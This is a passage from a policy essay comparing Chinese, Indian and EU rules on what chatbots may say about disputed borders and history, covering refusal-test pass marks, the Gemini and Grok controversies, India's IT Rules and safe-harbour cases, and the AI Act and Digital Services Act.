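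Under the standard, the subjects a Chinese chatbot must be willing to discuss overlap heavily with those on which it can most easily break the rules. The required subjects include history and the political system. A developer can't pass the test with a model that avoids them, so it has to produce one that discusses them acceptably.

Suppose a user in China asks where the border with India runs, and the chatbot replies that it can't help with disputed borders. If the question is in the bank of those the model should answer, that reply counts against the model. Some testers might treat giving India's claim equal space as undermining national unity. Only China's official line carries no risk. A careful account of who claims what might also pass, but it gains the developer nothing in the test.

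The standard doesn't provide approved answers or settle which bank a sensitive question belongs in. The provider initially compiles the banks, and could put a question about 1989 with those to refuse and a question about the founding of the People's Republic with those to answer. Regulators and outside testers also use the standard as a reference, and they may sort the questions differently.

### A worked example

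The appendix gives the minimum sample size and pass mark for each of these tests. The last column of this table shows results for an imaginary chatbot.

| Test | Smallest sample | Pass mark | Imaginary result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free of all 31 risks, checked by people | 1,000 answers | 900 or more clean | 930 clean |
| Free of all 31 risks, checked by software | 1,000 answers | 900 or more clean | 945 clean |
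| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | 285 or more refusals (95%) | 291 refusals |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | 15 or fewer refusals (5%) | 24 refusals |

The chatbot fails because it refuses 8% of the questions it should answer. It does well on content and refuses 97% of the questions it should refuse, but it has to meet every pass mark.

The developer might then train the model to refuse less often. Refusals on the questions it should answer fall from 24 to 12, which passes, but refusals on the forbidden questions also fall, from 291 to 280. That is 93.3%, so the chatbot fails again. To pass, the model has to distinguish between similar requests, such as one to explain how Tibet is governed and one for a leaflet urging Tibetans to break away.

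A model could pass while refusing most questions on one subject, because the 5% limit applies to the whole sample of 300 and not to each subject. If the 13 subjects have equal shares, about 23 questions concern history. A model could refuse 15 of those, about two thirds, and still pass if it answered everything else. A model whose overall refusal rate is above the limit could also pass by chance. If it would refuse 6% of the questions in a large bank, it has slightly better than a one-in-four chance of refusing no more than 15 in a random sample of 300.

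### Accuracy as "mainstream perception"

When a model has to answer a question, someone must decide whether the answer is right. The standard tells providers to make their models' output conform more closely to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception", but it doesn't define mainstream perception or specify whose counts.

This matters far more for a contested narrative than for the boiling point of water, because the test replaces evidence with agreement. Under due weight, editors are at least expected to look at what reliable sources have found. Mainstream perception could mean what most people in China believe, which on Aksai Chin would differ from what most people in India believe.

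The test is also partly circular. People in China form their view of the 1989 crackdown, if they have one, largely from media and websites that the government regulates, and a model that matches that view counts as accurate. I don't think the phrase is necessarily sinister, since a standard for chatbots needs some defence against fringe claims, but when history is disputed it mostly lets whoever shapes public opinion decide what is accurate.

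A provider has to count forbidden answers and wrong refusals, but not factual errors such as wrong dates. The test methods set no pass mark for accuracy, and evaluators only check that the provider has rules and technical measures for improving it.

### Maps and martyrs

The last of the eight "core values" risks covers content that other laws prohibit, so rules that China wrote long before chatbots also apply to models. Two sets of these rules directly concern borders and history.

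The State Council's Map Management Regulations, in force since 2016, require maps to draw China's border according to an official standard map, which places Aksai Chin and Taiwan inside China. Most maps also need official approval before publication. The regulations are a poor fit for a chatbot's text answers but a better fit for the images it generates, which the Interim Measures cover. If a model drew a map with Aksai Chin inside India, a Chinese publisher could not lawfully print it.

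The Law on the Protection of Heroes and Martyrs, a memory law in force since May 2018, forbids people to distort, defame or deny the deeds and spirit of those the state honours. Since March 2021 the Criminal Law has allowed up to three years in prison for serious cases of insulting or slandering them. That year a court in Nanjing sentenced a blogger, Qiu Ziming, to eight months after he questioned the official account of Chinese deaths in a 2020 clash with Indian troops.

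Heroic martyrs are also on the list of subjects a model must be willing to discuss. A chatbot therefore has to answer a question about soldiers who died on the Indian border without casting doubt on the official account. The number of deaths, like the remains under the mosque at Ayodhya, is a question of evidence, but Chinese law makes it risky to weigh that evidence in public.

### What the courts added in 2026

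Regulators mostly act before a chatbot reaches the public, through filing and assessment. Their decisions are hard to study because they publish no judgment when a provider's registration stalls. Court decisions are easier to follow, and in 2026 the courts gave providers more leeway than one might expect from the standard.

In June 2025 a user asked a chatbot about university admissions and received a wrong campus address. The chatbot kept saying the address was correct and "promised" to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, so the user sued. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim in January 2026, according to Liang, a lawyer who has written about the case, and neither side appealed. In March the president of the Supreme People's Court told the national legislature that judges had respected a "margin for error" in new technology, Dang reported in the South China Morning Post.

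The Supreme People's Court published its first general guidance on AI disputes, *Opinions on Adjudicating Disputes Involving Artificial Intelligence in Accordance with the Law* (2026), on 7 September 2026. Its 24 articles create no new law. *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, by the lawyer Zhao, describes it as a policy document that guides judges in applying existing statutes but carries considerable practical authority.

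Under the guidance, someone who sues over an AI system's output must usually show that the defendant was at fault, and judges should consider what precautions were technically possible. If a chatbot's output damages a person's reputation or privacy, that person can notify the provider, with initial evidence and proof of identity. The provider becomes liable if it then fails to act promptly. Si Yanli, a court official, defended this form of safe harbour by arguing that providers can't foresee what users will type or review every result (Lv, 2026, *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance*).

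Courts can still hold providers liable. The court's own newspaper, People's Court Daily, mentioned a case in which judges did so after a model invented criminal charges. China Youth Daily reported that victims can also ask for an urgent order requiring a provider to limit the damage.

One article comes close to the subject of heroes and martyrs. It lets close relatives sue if someone makes an unauthorised digital likeness of a dead person and harms that person's name, image or reputation. The drafters added this after the court's judicial committee asked for it. It mainly responds to the fashion for "reviving" the dead with AI, but its wording could also cover an unflattering talking portrait of a historical figure whose family is still alive.

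None of this gives anyone a way to complain that a chatbot's account of history is one-sided. The notice procedure protects people whose own rights are affected, and a Uyghur reader who thinks an answer about Xinjiang is slanted has no such right. The guidance treats the state's interests as a criminal matter and calls for severe punishment of people who deliberately use AI to endanger national security.

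Si's practical argument, that providers can't reasonably review every answer for defamation, applies to separatism too. But the standard calls for providers to build keyword lists and refusal tests for political risks in advance. It requires neither for defamation, although defamation is among the 31 risks and counts towards the 90%. The state is therefore protected before launch, while a private person has to notice the damage and complain.

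### The government's case and the reply

The government presents all this as a balance between development and security. Article 1 of the Interim Measures, in Digital Policy Alert's translation, lists their aims as promoting the healthy development of generative AI and protecting national security, the public interest and the rights of citizens and organisations. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 put a similar balance into statute. Article 20 promises state support for research, computing power and training data, and calls for stronger risk monitoring and supervision.

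Zou Xuegeng, a law professor in Beijing, defended the approach in Guangming Daily, a Communist Party newspaper, in September 2026. His article appears in English in Cowhig (2026), *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*. Zou argues that the law regulates AI without treating it simply as a danger to contain. His main examples of harm are face-swapping and voice cloning, which criminals have used for fraud.

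Those examples are persuasive, but they support the rules on impersonation better than the rules on separatism. A stronger defence of the political rules is that chatbots reach millions of people, and a state that has seen ethnic violence has good reason to worry about their answers. Defenders could add that foreign companies have no obvious right to set the terms of a country's public debate. They could also say that China has at least published its requirements, with numbers, so that a company can test its model before launch, and that the rule against needless refusal protects users from blanket refusals, the easiest way to censor.

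I find the last two points the most convincing, and critics should concede them. Many governments have pressured platforms without publishing anything so specific.

The Chinese government is itself a party to these disputes. It claims Taiwan and Aksai Chin, and it answers for what happened in 1989. Its rule against harming the national image lets it treat criticism of itself as a safety defect, in the same list as pornography. The government could reply that its motive is to preserve stability, not to establish any account of history as true. That might satisfy Patten's test of neutral justification, but the rule still fails his test of neutral treatment, because the list of risks protects the unity and image of China but of no other country.

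Precise thresholds don't remove the vagueness either. A 90% pass mark still depends on a tester's judgment of which answers are acceptable, and the categories the tester applies are vague. When vague rules carry serious consequences, companies tend to be more cautious than the text requires.

Independent courts could narrow the categories over time, but the 2026 guidance calls for closer coordination between judges, internet regulators and the police, according to Zhao. The drafters consulted government departments, industry and scholars but not the general public, and the Supreme People's Court Monitor, a blog on the court, surmises in *The Evolving Relationship Between the National People's Congress* (2026) that the Party's propaganda department was among them. It also cites Ma Chao, a Chinese legal scholar whose work on cooperation between courts and regulators raises concerns about judicial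 neutrality, though he was writing about administrative cases in general, not AI.

### How far can anyone enforce the standard?

CSET doubts that the stricter parts of the standard can be enforced, given "cutthroat competition" and the speed at which Chinese companies release new models. Providers have to repeat their safety assessment after every important update, and competition will tempt them to cut corners.

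The doubt probably applies more to some provisions than to others. CSET raises it right after describing the very demanding rules on personal information and copyright. A provider is supposed to have consent, or another legal basis, for the personal information in its training text, which may run to billions of pages. The Supreme People's Court has since issued less strict guidance, under which providers may generally train on personal information that is already lawfully public, within a reasonable scope, unless the person has refused or the use would affect them significantly.

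The political tests take little work by comparison. People must check at least 1,000 answers for forbidden content and 600 for refusals, which a small team could do in a few days. A provider that fails these tests could also lose its registration, so a company in a hurry has much less reason to skip them.

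## What does India require, and who there disagrees?

India has no law written for AI and no equivalent of China's test banks and pass marks. In the India chapter of a study by Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025), Sangeeta Mahapatra writes that the government regulates AI lightly to encourage growth but applies its older speech laws harshly. Developers therefore have to work out what their chatbots may say about Kashmir or Ayodhya from a 1961 statute on maps, criminal provisions with roots in British rule, rules meant for social media, and ministry letters that may not be legally binding. Indian judges, lawyers and officials disagree about much of this.

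### Gemini and the prime minister

In February 2024, about two months before a general election, a user asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi is a fascist. According to Scroll.in's *What do a minister's threats against Google's chatbot mean for AI*, Gemini replied that he had "been accused of implementing policies that some experts have characterised as fascist".

That answer is fairly mild, since it attributes the accusation without endorsing it. The stronger complaint was that Gemini was inconsistent, because screenshots circulated with the answer showed it sidestepping the same question about Donald Trump. Reporting what critics think of one leader while declining to discuss another fails Patten's test of neutral treatment, even if each answer would be defensible by itself.

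Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the minister of state for IT, went further and said that the answer broke both criminal law and the IT Rules, which govern online platforms. When Google explained that Gemini could be unreliable on political topics, he replied that this did not exempt the company from the law. He had also complained about Google in November 2023, after Gemini's predecessor, Bard, described the pro-government website OpIndia as biased and unreliable.

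On 1 March the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) told platforms in an advisory to get its "explicit permission" before offering "unreliable" AI models to "users on the Indian Internet". Sinha (2024), in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, adds that platforms had to make sure their systems did not permit bias or discrimination or threaten the integrity of elections. Companies had 15 days to report what they had done. The ministry suggested a pop-up to warn users that the answers might be wrong.

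Start-ups protested that only giant companies could afford to test a model and wait for approval. On 4 March Chandrasekhar posted on X that the advisory applied only to "significant platforms", though its text contains no such limit. In a second post he presented permission as a kind of insurance for companies that put undertested models on the public internet.

MeitY replaced the advisory on 15 March. The new version no longer required permission or a status report, according to a comparison by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Developers could release an untested model if they labelled its output as fallible. The ministry kept the warning about elections and added that users, as well as companies, could face prosecution.

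On 12 March, between the two advisories, Google announced that Gemini would decline many election questions in India. It had announced a similar restriction for the United States the previous December, so the row probably wasn't the main cause.

### Why lawyers doubted the advisory

Sinha objected mainly that an advisory has no statutory force. Ministries use advisories to explain existing law. The March text cited no law that would let the government demand approval before a launch, so a company that ignored the demand would have broken no specific law.

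Chandrasekhar's idea that permission was a form of insurance made this worse. No obvious provision allowed a ministry to forgive a model's illegal output in advance. If permission did protect companies, it was odd to exclude start-ups, which could least afford a prosecution.

Chandrasekhar accused Google of breaking Rule 3(1)(b) of the IT Rules, which lists the kinds of content that platforms must try to keep their users from posting. Nikhil Narendran, a technology lawyer, told Scroll.in that the rule covers only third-party information, meaning material that a platform hosts for someone else. But Gemini had learned from millions of opinions about Modi and composed its own sentence. Prateek Waghre, who then ran the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, pointed out that the rules don't mention bias. The Internet Governance Project, a research group, noted that they didn't expressly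 count AI models as intermediaries or publishers.

The terms "unreliable" and "undertested" were also hard to apply, because neither had a legal definition or an agreed technical meaning. Pranesh Prakash, a fellow at Yale Law School, observed that a chatbot's answers vary at random, so the same question could produce both lawful and unlawful replies. He also thought that people who ask whether someone is a fascist mostly want the answer to match their own moral views.

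The lawyers were probably right about the law, but the advisory could still do harm. The ministry had threatened prosecution, and a company with staff in Delhi and a very large market to lose may comply even if it could win in court. Waghre said companies would now have to operate under ambiguity.

The government had a reasonable case for labels. Google conceded that Gemini was unreliable on politics, and asking for a warning saying so just before an election isn't censorship. But if the ministry was concerned about reliability, it was inconsistent. Krutrim, an Indian chatbot, opened to the public on 26 February 2024, and users soon found it full of errors and fabrications. The Internet Governance Project observed that this drew much less attention than Gemini's answer.

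Krutrim's founder, Bhavish Aggarwal, had advertised the model by comparing its answer with ChatGPT's on whether India was a country before British rule. Krutrim's answer was yes, while ChatGPT's was that India was "not a single unified country in the modern sense". Aggarwal presented the difference as a reason to build India's own AI. Aditya Mukherjee, a historian at Jawaharlal Nehru University in Delhi, said that Krutrim's answer was wrong. The Mauryan and Mughal empires came close to the extent of today's India, he said, but neither matched it. Building a model in India therefore does not guarantee answers that Indian historians accept, though someone who uses "country" to mean a shared civilisation would dispute Mukherjee's reading of the question.

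### Grok answers in public

In March 2025 xAI's Grok went much further than Gemini had a year earlier. After it answered an Indian user on X with Hindi slang and an insult, many other users began asking it about politics. It rated the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi as more honest than Modi and described Modi's interviews as often seeming scripted.

When users also asked about the Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh (RSS), the Hindu nationalist organisation from which Modi's party grew, Grok said it had played no significant part in the struggle for independence. That claim is contested, but a good deal of evidence supports it. Most historians agree that the RSS, as an organisation, stayed out of the main campaigns against British rule. Its supporters reply that its founder, K. B. Hedgewar, went to jail for joining a civil disobedience campaign in 1930. A careful answer would include both facts. A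 chatbot has no need, however, to rank two politicians by honesty, which is a moral judgement.

Officials told reporters that they were in touch with X about Grok's language but had not sent the company a notice. The ministry wrote formally to X in January 2026 and gave it 72 hours to respond, but that letter concerned sexualised images of women that Grok had generated. The government had responded to Gemini's attributed sentence about Modi with an advisory for the whole industry, but it responded to Grok's cruder remarks by talking to X, so a developer can't learn from these two episodes what it will tolerate.

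Grok is arguably more exposed legally than Gemini. Nikhil Pahwa, founder of the technology policy outlet MediaNama, argued in 2024 that a chat with Gemini is private and that whoever posts a screenshot of it is the publisher. Grok often replies in public threads.

### Maps, insults and enmity

The clearest binding rule concerns maps. Under the Criminal Law Amendment Act of 1961, anyone who publishes a map of India that differs from those of the Survey of India, the national mapping agency, faces up to six months in prison, a fine or both. The prosecutor doesn't have to show that the map did any harm, but only the government can bring the complaint that starts a court case.

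The same Act makes it a separate offence to question India's territorial integrity or frontiers, in words or pictures, in a way that is likely to harm the country's safety or security. The maximum sentence is three years.

Indian law is therefore much stricter about pictures of the border than about sentences. A developer whose chatbot writes "India claims Aksai Chin, and China controls it" faces very little legal risk, since Indian ministers themselves complain about the Chinese presence. But if the chatbot draws a map with the border along the line of actual control, nobody may lawfully publish that map in India. The developer could use Pahwa's argument and say that a picture for one user isn't published, but that defence is weak for a company that serves the same picture to everyone who asks.

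Companies have reason to take this seriously. In June 2021 a map on Twitter's website showed Jammu and Kashmir and Ladakh outside India. Police in Uttar Pradesh registered a case under other provisions against the head of Twitter's Indian business, who presumably had not drawn the map himself, and Twitter took it down.

The main provisions on religion are in the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, the criminal code that replaced the colonial one in July 2024. Section 299 punishes insults to a group's religion or religious beliefs, but only if the speaker acts with the "deliberate and malicious intention" of outraging that group's feelings. Section 196 punishes promoting enmity between groups on grounds such as religion, race or language. Both offences normally carry up to three years in prison.

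The Supreme Court has also read a requirement of intent into the enmity offence. In *Manzar Sayeed Khan v State of Maharashtra* (2007), it threw out a criminal case over a book by the American scholar James Laine about Shivaji, a seventeenth-century king whom many people in western India revere. The judges found nothing to show that Laine or his publishers meant to stir up enmity. But by then Oxford University Press had withdrawn the book in India, in 2003, and a mob had ransacked a research institute that had helped Laine.

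A chatbot has no intentions, so a prosecutor would have to find malice in a person, such as an engineer who wrote a hostile system prompt or a user who asked for an insult. An answer that attributes Ram's birth at Ayodhya to Hindu belief clearly falls short of the offence. Even the word "mythical" in an otherwise serious answer is not a malicious insult. A court needs the government's sanction before it can try either offence, but the police can register a complaint and start asking questions without it, which is enough to deter many companies.

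### What the IT Rules cover since February 2026

The IT Rules apply to "intermediaries", services that handle information on behalf of other people. MeitY issued them in 2021 and amended them on 10 February 2026, with effect from 20 February. An intermediary now has three hours, down from 36, to act on a takedown order from a court or the government, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026).

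A company can remove an obvious forgery within three hours, but that is too little time to check whether a statement about a medieval temple is accurate, let alone lawful. A cautious company will therefore remove the statement first and check it later.

Takedown is also poorly suited to chatbots. A platform can delete one of Grok's posts or a shared link to a conversation, but the model can still generate the same answer for the next user unless the developer adds a filter or retrains it. The amended rules move toward prevention for synthetic media by requiring services that generate it to use technical measures to stop users from making unlawful material, including false records and deceptive portrayals of people or events.

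The amendments also require a prominent label and permanent identifying data on "synthetically generated information". According to Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*, the term covers only audio, visual or audio-visual information that looks real and shows people or events in a way that viewers could not tell from the real thing. The labelling duty therefore doesn't cover a chatbot's written answers. A chatbot could give a slanted written account of the crowd at the Babri Masjid in 1992 without a label, although a lifelike AI-generated video of the same scene would need one.

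The labelling duty probably doesn't cover generated maps either, since a map doesn't depict a person or an event. The 1961 Act still applies to them, and a label saying "made with AI" would be no defence under it.

Text without a label can still be unlawful. According to Bar and Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI generated content* (2026), the amendments clarify that the rules on information used for unlawful acts extend to synthetic content. The amendments add to the older duties, which already applied to both text and video.

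### Does a chatbot have safe harbour?

Section 79 of the Information Technology Act of 2000 gives intermediaries safe harbour. According to Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026), an intermediary must exercise due diligence and must not initiate a message, choose who receives it or modify its contents. It loses the protection if it fails to remove unlawful content after a court order or government notice.

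A chatbot fits poorly into the legal category of intermediary, because it writes the answer itself. The Calcutta High Court considered this problem when IndiaMart, an online marketplace for businesses, complained that ChatGPT left out its links while showing those of its rivals. IndiaMart argued that ChatGPT works like a search engine and is therefore an intermediary, bound by a rule against discrimination.

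Justice Ravi Krishan Kapur refused an interim order on 20 May 2026 (Sourav, *ChatGPT Is 'Originator', Not 'Intermediary' Under IT Act*, 2026). He reasoned that a search engine ranks existing pages, whereas ChatGPT generates something new. His preliminary view was that this makes ChatGPT an "originator", the IT Act's term for someone who creates or sends a message. According to Prime Legal's *Denying Safe Harbor* (2026), he concluded that the rule against discrimination did not bind OpenAI.

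The ruling is provisional. SCC Online's *Is ChatGPT an Intermediary or an Originator Under India's IT Act?* reports that the judge called the question "complicated and vexed" and left it for a trial with technical evidence. He also thought Parliament would probably have to write new law. Critics argue that the user supplies the intention through the prompt, which would make the user the originator and the chatbot an advanced tool. This argument is more persuasive when someone asks for an insulting poem about a prophet than when someone asks where the border is.

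In July 2026 a member of Parliament asked the government whether chatbots are intermediaries, and whether it would issue guidelines to separate systems that lead users to other people's content from those that write their own. Jitin Prasada, a junior IT minister, replied that it depends on the nature of the service and the functions it performs, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026), and he announced no guidelines. His answer is defensible, since a chatbot that quotes a web page differs from one that generates text from its training, but it gives developers no basis for planning.

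Chandrasekhar treated Gemini as an intermediary so that he could apply the rules for intermediaries to it. Developers would like the safe harbour that intermediaries get without the duties that come with it. If a court upholds Kapur's view, the government loses the legal theory behind its 2024 charge and developers lose the safe harbour. Losing the safe harbour would matter less for the religious offences, which require intention anyway, than for maps, where publication alone can be an offence.

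### Two High Courts

Indian courts have ruled both for and against the government on online speech. In 2023 the IT ministry, MeitY, amended the IT Rules to let a central government fact-check unit identify online content about the government's business as "fake or false or misleading". A platform that left such content up risked losing safe harbour, its legal protection from liability for users' posts. The comedian Kunal Kamra and press organisations challenged the amendment in the Bombay High Court.

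Two judges disagreed about the amendment in January 2024. Justice Neela Gokhale would have upheld it, reasoning that the government is best placed to know the facts about its own work and that a platform could keep a disputed post up with a disclaimer. Justice Gautam Patel thought it made the government a judge in its own cause. A third judge, A. S. Chandurkar, sided with Patel that September. He found that the amendment's terms were too vague and that it violated the constitutional guarantees of equality and free speech. He also held that the state has no duty to keep citizens from receiving information it has identified as false.

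The ruling matters for contested narratives because much of recent history concerns government business. In 2020, Modi denied that Chinese troops had entered Indian territory in Ladakh, and the opposition disputed his denial. Under the 2023 amendment, officials could have labelled the opposition's version false, and platforms would have had to remove it or lose their legal protection.

A year later the Karnataka High Court took a very different view of official power in *X Corp v Union of India* (2025), a case about the procedure for blocking online content. Section 69A of the Information Technology Act lets the central government block content on listed grounds, such as sovereignty and public order, after a committee has reviewed the request. Officials had increasingly used Section 79 instead. Under that section, they tell a platform that content is unlawful, and the platform loses its safe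 harbour if it does nothing. They send these notices through an online portal called Sahyog. X argued that this amounted to blocking content without Section 69A's safeguards.

Justice M. Nagaprasanna dismissed X's petition in September 2025. He called Sahyog an instrument of public good and held that social media needs regulation. He also held that the constitutional right to free speech belongs to citizens, so an American company can't claim it. X said it would appeal.

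Foreign developers such as Google or OpenAI could object that a ministry had exceeded its powers, but on this view they could not claim a right to say what they like about Kashmir. An Indian who wants to read a model's answer might have a better case, as Kamra did.

The two rulings can be reconciled. The government can't make itself the judge of what is true about its own conduct, but it can tell a platform that particular content breaks the law. In practice, the boundary depends on how carefully officials write their notices. Human Rights Watch's *India proposed rules to expand online censorship* (2026) quotes a complaint that the faster route lacks hearings, independent review by a committee and public disclosure.

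There is a serious case for acting quickly, though. India has a long history of communal violence, and rumours have helped to start some of it. Courts are slow, as the Ayodhya case showed, and a false claim about a mosque can reach millions of phones in an afternoon. An elected government can fairly say that it, not the platform, has to answer for a riot. This argument is strongest for acting against incitement and forged video, and much weaker for acting against an attributed statement about the prime minister, which threatened nobody's safety.

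### Making advisories binding

In March 2026 MeitY published a draft amendment that would give its advisories legal force, settling the doubts about them. ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* reports that no rule had previously tied the safe harbour to obeying the ministry's directions, so platforms could contest them or delay without consequence. Under the draft, an intermediary would have to follow MeitY's clarifications, advisories, directions, standard operating procedures, codes of practice and guidelines to keep the safe harbour. This supports what Sinha and others said in 2024.

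The Internet Freedom Foundation objected that the ministry would gain "uncanalised power", Indian legal jargon for power that the statute granting it doesn't limit. ThePrint quotes the group's argument that such instruments aren't based on the ministry's power to make rules under the Act. The Global Network Initiative, whose members include large technology companies as well as human rights groups, warned in its *GNI Statement on Indias Draft IT Intermediary Guidelines* (2026) that platforms would start to treat an administrative preference like a lawful order and remove too much. Human Rights Watch said that ordinary users who comment on current affairs would have to follow the same code of ethics as news publishers.

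The companies in that alliance have an obvious interest in fewer duties, but the objection is sound regardless. The draft might also let the ministry regain some of the power it lost in Bombay. In October 2026, during a wave of protests, MeitY asked platforms to act quickly against misleading content (Hindustan Times, *MeitY urges platforms to act quickly on misleading content amid protests*, 2026). "Misleading" is one of the words Chandurkar had found too vague. A request like this does little damage on its own, but under the draft a platform that declined it could lose its safe harbour.

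An official said in August that MeitY might bring this part of the draft into force separately, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). The effect of that part on chatbots would still depend on whether they are intermediaries. If Kapur is right that ChatGPT is not one, OpenAI would have no safe harbour to lose by ignoring an advisory about its answers.

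### Autumn 2026

The most specific recent guidance on AI and borders came from a different ministry. On 21 October 2026 the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting advised private satellite television channels to limit AI tools to an assistive role and to use only Survey of India maps of the country. According to Nagaland Post's *Govt warns TV channels on code violations, AI use* (2026), it also told them to choose and brief panellists carefully so as to keep "communal or anti-national content" out of debates.

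This advisory has a firmer legal basis than the March 2024 one. The ministry tied it to the Programme Code, which binds broadcasters under a 1995 statute, and warned that violations may lead to action (Sultan, 2026, *MIB cautions TV channels on AI use*). The advisory doesn't apply to chatbots, but it may still influence them. A channel that uses a model to make its graphics will want one that draws the official border every time, and developers tend to supply what business customers ask for. Less than two weeks later, the ministry sent similar advice to streaming services and news sites, listing AI-generated content among nine areas of concern (Hindustan Times, 2026, *Centre asks OTT platforms, news sites to time-stamp visuals*).

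Officials are also reconsidering the safe harbour itself. In November one of them told Business Standard that a platform that uses algorithms to rank or suppress posts "is no longer just a pipeline". Only services that pass messages between users without interfering would keep the blanket protection. The talks are at an early stage, and the change would require amending the Act. A chatbot does far more than rank content, so the same reasoning would leave most chatbots without protection.

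In a concession to its critics, MeitY asked platforms on 2 December to show users the government takedown notices that affect them, including the alleged violation, as Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) reported. The request doesn't cover blocking orders under Section 69A, which can be issued on grounds of sovereignty, so a user whose map of Kashmir is blocked may still not learn why.

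A general AI law looks more likely than it did a year ago, but the government's consultation paper is late. On 8 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised the paper within a month, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). Two weeks later he said AI's risks now warrant a law, EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reported, although the government had said months earlier that it saw no need for a cross-sector law at that stage. The paper had not appeared by 6 December, and the ministry cited developments in advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). Vaishnaw had said the paper would focus on AI safety and deepfakes, so it may include little on how a chatbot should describe a border or a demolished mosque.

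## What does EU law require, and where do member states differ?

The European Union already has a general AI law, the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024; India is still considering one. Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers companies that offer AI in the EU wherever they are based, including OpenAI and DeepSeek. But the Act does not set an official account of any country's past or borders. Most rules on what people may say about history come from the 27 member states, and these rules differ from country to country. A second EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), helps to enforce them online.

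### What the AI Act asks of an answer

Article 5 of the AI Act bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A company can break the rule without meaning to distort anyone's behaviour, because the ban covers effects as well as aims.

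Suppose a user in Warsaw asks who carried out the massacre at Jedwabne, a town in German-occupied Poland, in July 1941. A Polish state investigation found that Polish residents, with German encouragement, murdered at least 340 of their Jewish neighbours, burning most of them alive in a barn. A chatbot that blames only the Germans is wrong. But it has used no hidden technique, and the user is unlikely to make a harmful decision because of its answer, so the ban almost certainly doesn't apply. It might apply to a chatbot that befriended members of one ethnic group and exploited their fears until they attacked another group.

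Article 50 regulates disclosure of an answer's origin, not its content. Developers must ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, and must put machine-readable marks on the text, images, audio and video their systems generate. Unlike India's labelling rule, Article 50 covers written answers, but a mark would identify a false account of Jedwabne only as machine-written, not as false.

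The Act places further duties on developers of the largest models, a group presumed to include any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. They must test the model, assess and reduce "systemic risks", and report serious incidents. These risks include large-scale harm to public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. That is broad enough to cover a model that fed propaganda to millions of people, but a single bad answer about Jedwabne falls far below that scale. A voluntary code of practice that the Commission endorsed in 2025 lists harmful manipulation among four risks that developers must always consider, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over the model.

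The Act therefore doesn't require an ordinary chatbot to answer questions about history, or to be accurate or balanced when it does. It sets accuracy requirements for "high-risk" systems, including those intended to influence how people vote, but a general-purpose chatbot isn't built for that. The only generated content that the Act bans by subject is child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images of identifiable people. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added these bans, and its preamble suggests refusal training and output filters as safeguards. China's standard requires much the same tools against separatist content.

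That regulation amended the AI Act from 27 July 2026 but mostly did not delay the rules for chatbots, as the dates in the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* show. Many people now believe that it delayed the whole Act, a summary that *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, calls misleading.

| Rule | Applies from | Changed in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
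| Ban on manipulation | 2 February 2025 | No |
| Duties for general-purpose models, including systemic-risk duties | 2 August 2025 (2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then) | No |
| Telling users that they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 | No |
| Machine-readable marks | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones | Yes, older systems gained four months |
| Bans on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | Yes, both are new |
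| Duties for high-risk uses, including systems meant to influence votes | 2 December 2027 | Yes, the date was 2 August 2026 |

The amendments also gave the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, sole authority under the Act over most chatbots whose maker also developed the model. A national regulator that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to investigate, and the office must say within four months whether it will. So if ChatGPT's answers were manipulative, the AI Office could fine OpenAI under the Act, but Poland's AI regulator couldn't. The fine for breaking the manipulation ban can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

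### How national law defines illegal content

The DSA governs online services such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Article 3 defines illegal content as information that breaks EU law or the law of any member state, provided that the national law complies with EU law. The DSA has no list of forbidden statements of its own. The same sentence can therefore be illegal in Poland and lawful in Portugal. A national order to remove content should normally apply only in the country that issued it, so that the strictest country doesn't set the rule for everyone.

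The DSA also gives services a safe harbour from liability for content their users supply. A developer that claimed this protection for its model's answers would face the objection Justice Kapur raised about ChatGPT in Calcutta, since the user supplied only the question.

The DSA places its heaviest duties on services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. They must assess and reduce the systemic risks their services create, pay for independent audits, and give researchers access to data. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections and free expression, so a chatbot that refused every question about the Holocaust would reduce the risk of spreading illegal content but increase the risk to free expression. Unlike China's standard, the DSA sets no pass mark. Each company writes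 its own assessment, and the auditors and the Commission decide whether it is good enough.

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It was the first AI chatbot designated under the Digital Services Act, according to Stanciuc (2026), *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

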